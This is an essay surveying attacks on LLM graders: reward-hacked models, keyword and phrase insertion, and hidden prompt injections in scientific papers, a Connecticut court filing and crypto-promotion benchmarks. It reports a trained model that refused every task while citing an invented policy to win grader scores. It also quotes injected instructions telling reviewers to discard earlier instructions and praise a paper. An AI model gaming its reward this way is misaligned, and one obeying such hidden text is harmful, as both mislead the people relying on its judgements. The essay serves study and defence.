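Reasoning graders still fail against a model that has been trained long enough on their scores. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to score well with such graders. One of them, based on Llama 3.1 8B, learned to refuse whatever task it was given, cite an invented policy that forbade the task, and then praise the refusal. The researchers read about 100 of its outputs and found this pattern in all of them.

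OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a far larger reasoning model, also gave these refusals high scores. It failed to detect the trick even when Liu and colleagues added various warnings about it to the prompt. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, graded a newer version of Arena-Hard, where the refusals scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The small model had trained on absolute scores, but this benchmark uses pairwise comparisons, so the null-model result has in effect been repeated with newer graders. The small model scored much lower on the benchmark's harder technical questions, at 39.1%, though a version trained on pairwise verdicts reached 86.2%.

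Persuasive wording also works better than the null-model study would suggest, since the self-praise there had no answer to embellish. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to flawed solutions and found that all its graders were vulnerable. In pairwise comparisons, the flawed solutions sometimes ranked above better ones.

The laboratory result most relevant to compliance may be a less spectacular one from search engine research, where language models grade how relevant a passage is to a query. In July 2026, in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues inserted the query's words into passages, in eight languages, and measured how often the grader rated a passage as more relevant than human assessors had. Depending on the language, this rate rose from 22% to between 25% and 31% for gpt-oss-20b,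 and from 26% to between 30% and 38% for Qwen3 32B.

Inserted instructions had larger but less predictable effects. An English instruction raised gpt-oss-20b's rate to 69%, while the same instruction in Swahili lowered it to 18%, below its starting rate. Qwen3 32B was most vulnerable in Russian, at 62%. A regulator that accepts documents in several languages would therefore learn little from testing its grader in English alone. A filter designed to remove injected instructions caught most of them, but it usually left the query words in place because they look like the ordinary content of an honest passage.

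### Transfer and the secret grader

A text transfers if it also raises the score given by a grader other than the one its author practised on. An auditor who keeps the grader secret forces the author to practise on a substitute, and relies on the text transferring poorly. Raina and colleagues tested transfer by giving the phrases they had found on FlanT5-xl to the other three models. The table shows average scores for overall quality, out of 5.

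| Grader | Summaries, before | Summaries, with phrase | Replies, before | Replies, with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-xl (source of the phrases) | 3.73 | 4.74 | 2.93 | 4.63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.74 | 4.44 | 2.32 | 3.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.92 | 1.83 | 1.57 | 1.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.76 | 3.52 | 2.57 | 2.36 |

According to the paper's abstract, transferred phrases produce maximum scores whatever the text, but these figures show a much weaker effect. The phrases raised Llama 2's scores, barely changed Mistral's and lowered GPT-3.5's. When GPT-3.5 graded replies, the first three words of the phrase raised the score to 3.61, but adding the fourth lowered it below its starting point. An author who couldn't test the phrase on GPT-3.5 would not have known to stop after three words.

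Whether secrecy works also depends on what the auditor hides. Zheng and colleagues tried hiding only the prompt, with Llama 3 8B as the grader. Text tuned on reworded versions of the official prompt won 92.1% of comparisons when tested on the real one, against 95.4% for text tuned on the real prompt. Changing the model made far more difference. A simpler version of the text, written by hand, won 76.8% of comparisons with GPT-4 as the grader, but 2.9% with Llama 3 8B and 0.4% with Llama 3 70B. They suspect that the Llama models were worse at following instructions and so less likely to follow the planted ones. If so, a better model can be easier to fool in this way.

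Later work also finds that tricks transfer unevenly between models. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested graders that check whether chatbot replies are safe. An addition that reversed 19.9% of one model's correct verdicts reversed between 0.3% and 8.3% of the correct verdicts of five other models. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) reports that graders share a bias towards longer text but otherwise have different weaknesses, and that tricks that work on one grader may fail on a second even when tricks that work on the second also work on the first. However, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) found that altered images prepared on a small open model also misled GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

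The experiments by Liu and colleagues offer some evidence about when transfer happens. Models trained against graders without reasoning got nearly perfect scores from those graders but did not fool gpt-oss-120b. The refusals that did fool it came from training against a small grader that had first learned from about 164,000 of gpt-oss-120b's judgements, including the reasoning behind them. No auditor would hand out that many explained judgements, but a company that guessed an auditor was using gpt-oss-120b could download the model for free and produce them itself.

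Keeping the model secret therefore seems to protect an auditor somewhat, while keeping only the prompt secret seems to help very little. Even a secret model gives limited protection, because there are only a few leading model families and a company can test its document on all of them. A company can also exploit graders' bias towards length without knowing which model the auditor uses. A sentence that raises the score from only one grader in four is still worth adding if it takes no effort, reads like ordinary prose and doesn't lower the scores from the other three.

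### How far this applies to compliance documents

None of these texts was a compliance document, so the results may not apply to one. Four words are a noticeable part of a three-sentence summary but a tiny part of a hundred-page safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). No published study seems to have measured how the effect of such a phrase shrinks as a document gets longer. No company would file a blank page or a refusal with a regulator, because anyone who opened it would notice.

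Length may offer less protection than this suggests, because graders of AI documentation tend to process documents in small pieces. Marino and colleagues scored excerpts against one article of the law at a time, and Mamirov and colleagues' software labels one topic at a time. For graders like these, the equivalent of a near-empty answer is a section with the right heading and one stock sentence under it, which could plausibly appear in a real filing. Zhao's graders were also given the correct answer, while a compliance grader has only the rule and the company's own account, so it has less to check an empty section against.

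The percentages shouldn't be carried over to compliance grading. The most extreme ones come from texts that no company could submit, or from long training runs against a grader. Keyword insertion requires neither, and Vo and colleagues raised the rate of overrating by 3 to 12 percentage points by inserting words from the query. An author who knows the rubric can insert its words just as easily.

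## Hidden instructions in scientific papers and a court filing

People have also tried to steer language models with text in real documents. The best-documented cases are scientific papers, which reviewers may hand to a chatbot, and a court filing in a Connecticut lawsuit. These are not compliance documents, but like an audited organisation, a scientist who needs publications or a party to a lawsuit wants a favourable reading and writes the document that a model might read.

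### Hidden prompts in preprints

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported hidden prompts in 17 preprints on arXiv, a site where researchers post manuscripts before peer review. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan and KAIST in South Korea. Most of the papers were in computer science. The authors had hidden the prompts in white or tiny type.

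Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched again a few days later and found 18 papers with hidden prompts. In ten papers the prompt demanded a positive review, in three it told the model to recommend acceptance, and in two it did both. The other three had a much longer prompt that listed strengths for the review to praise and minor, easily fixed weaknesses for it to mention. This version is probably the hardest to catch from the review alone, because a review with a few small criticisms looks more natural than one with none.

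The same wording appeared in many papers, which suggests to Lin that authors copied it from one another. Copying would also explain why the prompts were so crude. Probably few authors had tested whether the text worked on any particular model.

One paper came from the National University of Singapore. According to CNA's *NUS researchers tried to influence AI-generated peer reviews*, the prompt was in the paper's second version, dated 22 May 2025, but not in the third, dated 24 June, about a week before Nikkei Asia published its story. The prompt could still be found only because arXiv keeps old versions. The university called the prompt "an apparent attempt to influence AI-generated peer reviews" and an inappropriate use of AI.

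### The claim that the text was a trap

One author planned to withdraw the paper, and Gibney (2025), in *Scientists hide messages in papers to game AI peer review*, reported that several of the preprints would be taken down. Another author, a Waseda professor, defended the practice. According to iAfrica, the professor said the text was a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI even though conferences forbid it.

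Hidden text can work as a trap. Lin gives the example of teachers who hide a request for odd, unrelated words in an essay assignment to expose students who paste the assignment into a chatbot. Such a trap calls for something conspicuous that doesn't benefit the person who set it, whereas all of the prompts in the 18 papers called for something that would help the author.

The hidden instructions would also have worked poorly as traps, because an author who receives a glowing review can't tell whether the reviewer used a chatbot or liked the paper. To expose cheating, an author would need a sign that honest reviews lack.

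Some authors may still have believed in the defence, and others may have copied the text without much thought. Lin therefore calls hidden prompts a "questionable research practice", a category less serious than fraud that doesn't require proof of intent. Lin would reserve harsher labels for proven cases of deliberate deception that affected an editor's decision.

Conferences can also use hidden prompts legitimately, to detect AI-written reviews. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a roundup from July 2026, lists a report that hidden prompts at a conference had caught such reviews. Some scientists objected to the method. Authors use the same technique, but a conference that checks its reviewers' work gains nothing from what a review says.

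### Responses from conferences and publishers

By the summer of 2025, ICML, another large machine-learning conference, had accepted papers that its organisers later found to contain hidden prompts, according to Murray's *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents software for detecting such text. Murray also found hidden prompts in many CVs, in student theses and in a book chapter.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* that ICLR's policy for 2026 classifies hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct. In September 2026, Retraction Watch listed new guidelines in South Korea that ban hidden prompts and restrict the use of AI.

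The rules for reviewers differ much more. In July 2025, the publisher Elsevier banned AI from peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it. Lin reports that 46% of the top 100 medical journals prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed it under conditions and 22% gave no guidance. ICML has two sets of rules for its 2026 conference, one of which lets reviewers use language models that protect the papers' confidentiality.

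AAAI, a general AI conference, has gone furthest in using AI for peer review. Starting with its 2026 meeting, every submitted paper gets an AI-written review as well as human reviews. The AI review contains a summary, a check of the literature and technical criticism, but no score, and people make the final decision. Leaving out the score removes the easiest target for a hidden prompt, although an author could still try to use one to soften the criticism.

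Once a conference uses AI reviews officially, the trap defence no longer makes sense, because there is no rule-breaking reviewer to catch. The author also knows that a model will read the paper. A company that sends a compliance document to a regulator with a publicly known grader would be in the same position.

### Two cases from November 2026

In July 2025, Lin found no sign of hidden prompts in published, peer-reviewed papers. By November 2026, at least one had appeared, in an article by five academics at Northeast Forestry University in China, published in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, a Taylor & Francis journal. The prompt told a model to discard its earlier instructions, write a positive review and leave out anything negative. Jones (2026), in *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers*, reports that Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor in Montreal, raised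 the alarm on LinkedIn. Arsel blamed reviewers who don't read the papers, authors who game a ruthless system, and publishers who automate steps such as copyediting.

Taylor & Francis investigated the article and retracted it for breaching its editorial policies (Times Higher Education, *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation*, 2026). According to Retraction Watch's reporting, summarised by the trade site Tomorrow's Publisher in *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026), the authors admitted to Taylor & Francis that they had put the prompt in the data availability statement of a revised manuscript, in white one-point type.

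If that account is right, the prompt was added after the first submission. Journals usually ask for a revision once reviewers have commented, so the authors may have been reacting to critical comments, or to a suspicion that a chatbot had written them. Neither the lead author nor the university answered Jones's questions, so the authors' reasons are unknown.

The second case involved a subtler prompt, hidden in a figure of a paper on SSRN, another preprint site. Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for errors and misconduct in published work, found it. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that the type was tiny and exactly the same colour as the graph around it. The prompt asked for a balanced review with a favourable conclusion, which would look less suspicious than pure praise.

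Brown found it with a search engine and then a word search inside the PDF. The version a journal later published doesn't contain the text. Outsiders can't tell whether the authors sent the journal a clean copy from the start or removed the text after the review.

### How common the practice is

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of how common hidden prompts are. The 17 or 18 papers from 2025 are very few compared with the more than 21,000 submissions that one conference, NeurIPS, received that year. But Lin stresses that the count is a minimum. It came from searching public sites for particular phrases, so it missed prompts that were worded differently. It also missed papers that contained a hidden prompt in the confidential submission but not in the public copy.

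The Singapore paper and Brown's preprint show that such differences between versions occur. In both cases, the copy containing the prompt was public. A careful author would put the prompt only in the copy submitted to the conference, leaving no trace outside the conference's own files. Organisers could search all their submissions and publish the share that contain hidden prompts. That would be much better evidence of how common the practice is than a list of papers whose public copies contained them.

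It is easier to estimate how often there is a model to influence. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* cites work by Latona and colleagues, who put the share of ICLR 2024 reviews written with AI help at 15.8% or more. If a paper gets four reviews, and reviewers decide independently whether to use AI, then

chance of at least one AI-assisted review = 1 − (1 − 0.158)⁴ ≈ 50%

The share has probably risen since then. Li, Xiong and colleagues cite a survey in which over half of researchers said they use AI tools during peer review. Some of these reviewers only use a model to polish their own text, and a hidden prompt can do little harm if the model never reads the paper. Even so, if an author adds an invisible line, there is a fair chance that a model will read it.

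### Experiments on older models

In early experiments, it was hard to measure whether models follow the hidden line, because many models recommend almost every paper. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, collected about 1,000 reviews of ICLR 2024 papers from a wide range of models. Very simple hidden prompts raised the acceptance rate to as much as 100%, but many models were already biased towards acceptance and recommended over 95% of papers. A prompt that raises acceptance from 96% to 100% changes the recommendation for only four papers in a hundred, even though it works on every paper the model would otherwise have rejected.

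Real prompts from arXiv papers can also fail. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu and colleagues (2025) put one into two papers and had OpenAI's GPT-4o review them, repeating the test five times. GPT-4o still listed weaknesses, although the prompt told it not to. It had already given the two papers average ratings of 8.3 and 8 without the prompt, so Collu and colleagues conclude that the request for a positive review cannot be considered effective. According to *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It.* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, the more careful prompts that Collu and colleagues wrote themselves did reliably change the tone of reviews.

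A better test starts with a paper that the model would not otherwise accept. Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, made three more versions of a urology paper, with deliberate flaws in the methods, the results or the discussion. They then hid a sentence in white type that praised the article and recommended acceptance, phrased as someone's opinion rather than as an order. Three small commercial models reviewed every version 30 times under each set of conditions and scored it from 1 to 5.

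| Model | Average score, clean | Average score, with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.14 | 4.85 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.00 | 4.99 |

Adding the hidden text raised the share of reviews recommending acceptance from zero to nearly 100%. The reviews also reported fewer faults, and the share that caught every planted flaw in the methods fell from 56.3% to 25.6%. This matters when a person checks the model's reasons, because that person would see a high score and a shorter list of problems.

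Choi and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt that encouraged criticism. Two models still recommended acceptance every time. GPT-4o mini almost never did, but it recommended only minor revisions for every manuscript and still scored them higher than the clean versions. In an informal test, by contrast, Lin found that hidden prompts had no effect when the reviewer asked outright for a negative review, but a grader told to be negative is useless for other reasons.

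These three models were already cheap and old when the results came out in January 2026, and all the manuscripts were versions of one paper. The experiment shows that the effect can be very large, but not how large it would be for a typical paper or a better model.

### Warnings and larger models

In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) used more papers and stronger models. They collected 180 recent manuscripts on heart medicine and intensive care, half preprints and half published articles, and asked four chatbots whether to accept or reject each one. Then they hid a line of white text between the abstract and the introduction that asked for the opposite recommendation, and asked the chatbots again. The recommendation changed in 608 of 720 cases (84.4%). DeepSeek-V3 changed its recommendation every time, Gemini 2.5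 Flash in 97.8% of cases, GPT-4 in 82.8% and Claude Opus 4 in 57.2%.

In a third round, Tomazini and colleagues told the models to ignore and report any recommendation inside the manuscript. The models' recommendations still differed from the originals in 76.8% of cases, and the researchers conclude that a warning doesn't meaningfully reduce the danger.

Those figures are a misleading guide to whether hidden text can get authors a better verdict. The chatbots had accepted most manuscripts at first, so in 643 of the 720 cases the hidden text asked for a rejection, which no author would want for their own paper. Only the other 77 cases resemble gaming, and they are listed separately in the published results.

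| Model | Manuscripts rejected at first | Accepted with hidden text | Accepted with hidden text and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32 | 15 | 3 |
| All four | 77 | 58 (75%) | 31 (40%) |

In these cases the warning nearly halved the success rate, and with Claude the rate fell from 15 in 32 to 3 in 32. So a warning seems worth including, though a 40% success rate is still far too high for a grader that anyone depends on.

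Even the 75% may be too high. Each chatbot reviewed each manuscript only once per round, and by chance alone it would have accepted some of the rejected ones on a second try. Tomazini and colleagues didn't rerun the clean manuscripts, so it is unknown how many of the 58, or of the 31, would have changed anyway.

Models that noticed the hidden text did not always resist it. After the warning, DeepSeek pointed out the hidden line in 61.1% of manuscripts, but its recommendation changed in 99.4%. Claude pointed it out in 98.8%, but its recommendation still changed in 38.9%. In the second round, before any warning, Claude had spotted the line in 19 manuscripts and refused to review them. A system that keeps only the final verdict would discard the models' most useful output, the report that somebody had tampered with the file.

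### Newer models

In the largest comparison, Li, Xiong and colleagues tested 12 models from five developers on 898 papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR. Their hidden text is harder to spot than white type because a person sees an ordinary line, such as a copyright notice, where software reads an instruction to review the paper positively.

They looked only at papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10 in their clean form, which avoids Keuper's problem of papers that have nothing to gain. For each model they calculated

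share raised = papers whose score rose with the hidden text ÷ papers scored below 8 when clean

share promoted = papers that reached 8 or more with the hidden text ÷ papers scored below 8 when clean

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised the scores of 9.50% of such weak or middling papers and promoted 1.78% to a score that suggests acceptance. The GPT-5 family as a whole was far more resistant than the other models, several of which promoted a substantial fraction of papers.

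Age doesn't fully explain the gap, because the other models included fairly recent ones such as Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. But these are smaller, cheaper models, so the comparison doesn't show how the best models from Google or Anthropic would have done. The GPT-5 models were also stricter to begin with. GPT-5.4 scored clean ICLR papers about half a point lower than human reviewers did, while Llama 3.3 70B scored them 1.5 to 1.8 points higher.

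*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey from September, also finds that some AI reviewers remain highly vulnerable while others are considerably more resistant. It describes a shift from open commands towards rewording and other manipulation that doesn't look like an instruction. This shift would make sense for authors if a hidden command succeeds with only 2% of weak papers and can end in a retraction, while a rewrite raises the score a little and breaks no rule.

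A regulator could conclude that the choice of model matters more than any wording of the prompt, and that it should test its own grader with hidden text before relying on it. Much stronger models have come out since these tests and may well resist simple commands better, but there seem to be no published results for them on this task.

### A court filing in Connecticut

In October 2025, Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group, a weight-loss surgery company, in the Connecticut Superior Court. He alleged privacy violations and discrimination, among other things. On 24 July 2026 he filed a "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default", according to Ifrah Law's *In the Age of AI, Litigators Must Read Between the Lines*. A default is a ruling against a party that has failed to respond as the rules require.

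The filing contained several notes in white three-point type, with instructions for any AI model reading it to produce text that agreed with the filing. In *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, Koebler (2026) reports finding the notes after downloading the documents from the court's website. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the hidden text also called for reversing the chief clerk's earlier denial of one of Elliott's motions.

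The court noticed that two of Elliott's filings had more white space than his others, looked closely, and found the concealed text without any special software. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, add that Judge Walter M. Spader Jr. was reading on paper at the time. The text took up room on the page even though nobody could read it. The copyright-notice method that Li, Xiong and colleagues used would not leave this extra white space.

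The court ordered Elliott to explain himself, and on 6 August Judge Spader issued a 14-page decision, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Spader describes the text as invisible to a human reader, fully legible to software, and designed to make any AI system favour the plaintiff. Spader held that this was incompatible with the good faith that Connecticut's court rules require of anyone who signs a filing.

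Spader's reasoning applies whether or not the trick could have worked. He wrote that a filing rests on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". Hidden text also deprives the other side of a chance to respond, and Spader compared it to having an automated agent communicate secretly with a juror during a trial. He did not object to AI itself, and praised it for helping people who can't afford a lawyer.

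Elliott lost electronic filing privileges as a penalty, according to Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight*. Bush and Gray think this is the first American decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court.

Elliott told Koebler that the hidden text was an "audit" of the court's systems. He argued that if the court had no AI reviewer, nobody would discover the text, and if it had one, the audit would reveal that. The first half was wrong, since the court had no AI reviewer and discovered the text anyway. The second half has the same weakness as the professor's trap. If a model had obeyed the text, the visible result would have been a decision in Elliott's favour, which he would have had little reason to report as an audit finding. His later filings didn't help his argument, since they contained more hidden text, including jokes and a link to a cartoon clip.

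Spader wrote that the court does not use AI to process documents in any way. The hidden text affected no ruling except the one that imposed a penalty for including it.

Other courts may be more exposed. Masnick (2026), in *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*, recalls that Scott Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana, had warned about hidden instructions a year earlier. Schlegel was concerned about tools that summarise briefs for judges, because such a tool reads all the text in a file and the judge sees only the summary. He also mentioned compliance checks as a possible target. Masnick adds that lawyers have since tried hidden text on several models, some of which quickly pointed it out while others didn't.

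### From an attempt to a changed decision

These cases show that authors try to influence models with hidden text, but none includes evidence that the text changed an official decision. For that to happen, a model would have to read the document for somebody with a say in the decision, the hidden text would have to reach the model intact and change its output, and the person or body in charge would have to decide differently because of that output.

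In Connecticut, the first step never happened. The public record on the retracted Taylor & Francis article shows that the authors wrote the prompt and the journal published the paper, but not whether any reviewer used a model. The same is true of the papers ICML had accepted. Some may have benefited from the prompt, but they may equally have been good enough without it.

The experiments provide evidence for only the third step, and for some models that evidence is convincing. They don't test the fourth, because they all ended with the model's recommendation, while a real editor has several reviews and can overrule any of them.

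A hidden instruction could face fewer obstacles in compliance grading than in peer review. If a regulator scores every filing with a model and acts on the score almost automatically, the instruction only has to remain in the text after file conversion and overcome the model's own resistance to produce a false pass. To test whether this had happened, an investigator would need the original file, the exact model and the prompt, and would have to run the grader many times with and without the hidden text. A regulator could keep these records, though few reviewers who paste a paper into a chatbot do.

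## Financial promotions that pass once compliance phrases are added

Phrase insertion is harder to prove than hidden text because the added sentences are visible. Sarkar's Principle-Bench, released in August 2026, tests phrase insertion on cryptoasset promotions, using a grader that applies the standards of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator.

### Two principles and the limits of a checklist

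Sarkar used two FCA principles, which are broad standards that each firm has to interpret for its own case. The first, in *COBS 4.2 Fair, clear and not misleading communications*, requires promotions to be fair, clear and not misleading. The second, in *PRIN 2A The Consumer Duty*, requires firms to act in good faith towards retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and support them in pursuing their financial objectives.

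A simple program could also check some FCA rules. *COBS 4 Communicating with clients, including financial promotions* requires many promotions to name the firm and to print risk warnings at least as large as most of the other text. Many real breaches seem about as easy to check for. IT Brief UK reports that Adclear, which sells an automated compliance checker, ran it on 57 crypto posts and found widespread breaches, often because basic disclosures were missing.

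No such check exists for "fair". FCA guidance says a firm shouldn't call a product "guaranteed" or "secure" unless the word can be a fair description and the firm prominently gives the information that makes it one. The same word can therefore be acceptable in one promotion and a breach in another. Fairness also depends on the audience, since a promotion for professional investors may leave out information that the public needs.

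Regulators accept this vagueness because they hope firms will work on substance instead of box-ticking or "creative compliance", which means satisfying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, as Julia Black describes in *Principles Based Regulation*. Black (2008) also warned that principles bring problems of interpretation and compliance, many of which detailed rules may not avoid either. The FCA has again asked whether broad outcomes work better than specific rules, this time for crypto, according to *applying the consumer duty to crypto rules vs outcomes in action*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters. A grader that rewards particular phrases would lead firms back to the box-ticking that principles were meant to end.

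### How Sarkar made the promotions

Principle-Bench has 168 promotions: 100 originals, 30 paraphrases, 28 manipulated versions and 10 borderline cases. Sarkar wrote a rubric for each principle and published it with a time stamp before any of the promotions existed, so that nobody could later adjust the criteria to suit the results. Each rubric has four criteria, marked from 1 to 5, and a rule for when to escalate a promotion.

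Sarkar then prepared 22 summaries based on public FCA material, such as guidance and ombudsman decisions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote each promotion from one of these summaries, a target verdict, a product, an audience and a channel. The target verdict also served as the correct answer.

Sarkar had a list of phrases typical of compliant or non-compliant promotions, and did not allow the model to copy them into the originals. For the manipulated versions, Sarkar had the model insert at least three of these phrases that pointed to the wrong verdict, while keeping the substance the same. The model refused 2 of the 30 requests because they openly asked it to fill misleading promotions with compliance language.

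A filter that searched for the exact sample phrases would catch every manipulated promotion in this collection and flag none of the originals. That result would not show how well the filter worked on real filings, because honest firms would write such phrases too.

### The grader's results

The main grader was also gpt-oss-120b. The table shows its accuracy on clean and manipulated promotions. Sarkar reports an average accuracy of 0.85 across both principles on clean texts, which implies about 0.96 for the first principle.

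| Principle | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Fair, clear and not misleading | about 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Consumer Duty | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The accuracy figures for the manipulated texts match 4 correct verdicts out of 15 on the Consumer Duty and 12 out of 13 on the other principle, which add up to the 28 texts. With samples this small, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 8% to 55% on the Consumer Duty and from about 64% to almost 100% on the other principle. The intervals don't overlap, so the gap between the principles is probably real, though its size is very uncertain.

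The criteria may explain the gap. For "fair, clear and not misleading", they are whether the fees are clear, the language is accessible, the presentation is fair, and risks and benefits are balanced. These are all properties of the promotion itself, so if a promotion plays down the risk of loss and the firm adds a sentence saying it presents risk fairly, the grader can compare that sentence with the rest of the text.

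The Consumer Duty criteria cover whether the product is appropriate for the customer, the fees are fair, the customer can bear a loss, and the firm meets its continuing duties. The answers depend largely on facts about the customer and the firm, and a promotion contains little that could contradict a reassuring sentence about either.

### Empty wording or a false statement

One of the sample phrases, "Client can absorb a total loss", makes a factual claim that matters to the verdict, although Sarkar's term "compliance theatre" suggests words without content. The FCA's guidance on the Duty says that a firm doesn't have to prevent losses from a product's inherent risks if it reasonably believes that the customer understands and accepts those risks. Whether that belief is reasonable depends partly on the customers' needs and characteristics, which surely include their capacity for loss.

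If the added sentence is true, it brings the promotion closer to compliance. If it is false, the firm has lied about its customers, and the grader's mistake is to believe a claim that nobody could check from the page. The experiment therefore partly tests how the grader handles false facts. But a careful grader should have doubted the sentence, because a promotion goes to many people and no firm could know that all of them can afford to lose everything.

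An FCA supervisor would look beyond the promotion to the firm's records. The FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024) covers how firms categorise clients, assess whether the product is appropriate for them, and apply the 24-hour cooling-off period, all of which those records document. For some criteria, the promotion may be the wrong document to grade. The FCA's *PRIN 2A.1 Application and purpose* says the detailed rules on price and customer support are likely to have limited relevance to a firm whose only activity under the Duty is communicating or approving a promotion.

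This also makes the labels less certain. Sarkar alone decided that the inserted phrases left each verdict unchanged, and says that no outside expert checked the labels. A compliance lawyer who accepted the added sentences as true might have passed some of the promotions that count as the grader's errors. For AIReg-Bench, by contrast, Marino and colleagues had legal experts score the model-written documents. Even a few changed labels would matter, because each of the 15 texts accounts for nearly seven percentage points.

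### How much of the fall the phrases caused

The figure falls from 0.74 to 0.27, but the two values come from different mixtures of texts. The clean promotions include both compliant and non-compliant ones, whereas the manipulation is meant to get non-compliant ones passed. A better baseline would be the share of clean non-compliant promotions that the grader caught.

That share could be far from 0.74. Suppose half of the clean promotions break the Duty. If the grader's only mistakes on clean texts were passing non-compliant promotions, it caught only 48% of them, and the phrases lowered its accuracy by 21 points. With 15 manipulated texts, a fall of that size could easily be chance. If its only mistakes were rejecting compliant promotions, it caught every non-compliant one, and the phrases lowered its accuracy by 73 points.

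Some evidence suggests that the grader's pass mark was badly set for the Consumer Duty. Sarkar found that the grader's score on any one of the four Duty criteria ranked a random compliant promotion above a random non-compliant one at least 92% of the time. A grader that ranks promotions this well should have got more than 74% of its verdicts right, so it was probably too lenient or too strict overall. If it was too lenient, many non-compliant promotions would have passed without any added phrases.

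A grader that passes 11 of 15 non-compliant promotions is no use to a regulator as a safeguard, whether or not the compliance phrases caused it to pass them.

### What a second grader can show

gpt-oss-120b both wrote and graded the promotions, so some of its errors might come from a bias towards its own style. Sarkar therefore had a second model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, grade the manipulated Consumer Duty texts. The two models agreed barely more often than chance (kappa = 0.16). Sarkar concludes that the failure comes from gpt-oss-120b, not from the texts.

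A low kappa can't establish that by itself, because it shows that the two graders gave different verdicts but not which of them was right. The table compares a grader that gets 4 of 15 texts right with each of three invented graders.

| Second grader right | Texts both got right | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 15 | 4 | 7 | 0.17 |
| 9 of 15 | 3 | 8 | 0.15 |
| 2 of 15 | 1 | 11 | 0.19 |

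A second grader could grade most of the manipulated promotions correctly, or do even worse than the first, and still produce a kappa close to Sarkar's. Measuring the second grader's own accuracy would distinguish these cases. If it is high, a regulator could solve much of the problem by changing models. If it is low, the inserted phrases cause errors in both models, and a panel of the two would often agree on the wrong answer. A middling kappa might also mean that one model accepts unsupported statements and the other doesn't, which would again raise doubts about the labels.

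### Cruder methods that look robust

Sarkar also tested methods that extract much less from a text. One counts keywords associated with compliance and non-compliance. Others use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar lists. Sarkar's own method, Ceca, can use either kind of representation to compare a promotion with the sample phrases:

criterion score = sigmoid (average similarity to compliant samples − average similarity to non-compliant samples)

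The sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Ceca then takes a weighted average over the criteria and adjusts it to act as a probability of compliance.

These methods average over many sample phrases, which limits what a firm gains by matching one of them. Ceca can also recalculate a score with any one phrase removed, so an auditor can see exactly how much that phrase contributed. But even with that explanation, the auditor couldn't rely much on the keyword version's verdicts, because it was right on only 53% of clean promotions, little better than chance.

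The embedding models were no better at telling compliant promotions from non-compliant ones, and on most criteria they did about as well as chance. On three of the eight criteria, mxbai-embed-large ranked compliant promotions below non-compliant ones more than 90% of the time. This may be because embeddings mostly reflect a text's subject, and an honest warning about fees has the same subject as a misleading claim about them.

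Such a method can look robust because its verdict hardly depends on the text. With MiniLM, a small embedding model, the raw scores for all the clean promotions fell between 0.476 and 0.522. The table compares Sarkar's grader on the Consumer Duty with two useless methods, assuming that half of the clean promotions comply and none of the manipulated ones do.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, manipulated | Change |
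|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Reject everything | 50% | 100% | +50 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74% | 27% | −47 points |

A regulator that chose its method by the last column alone would pick one that rejects every promotion, so Sarkar argues for reporting four properties together: accuracy, resistance to manipulation, stability when someone rewords a text, and calibration. A method is well calibrated if about 80% of the promotions it gives an 80% chance of compliance do comply. No method was best on all four properties.

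The two-stage cascade used a keyword count to decide the clear cases and sent the language model only promotions with a keyword score between 0.4 and 0.6. But 89% of promotions fell within that band, so the cascade saved only about one model call in nine. On clean texts, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 85% for the model alone.

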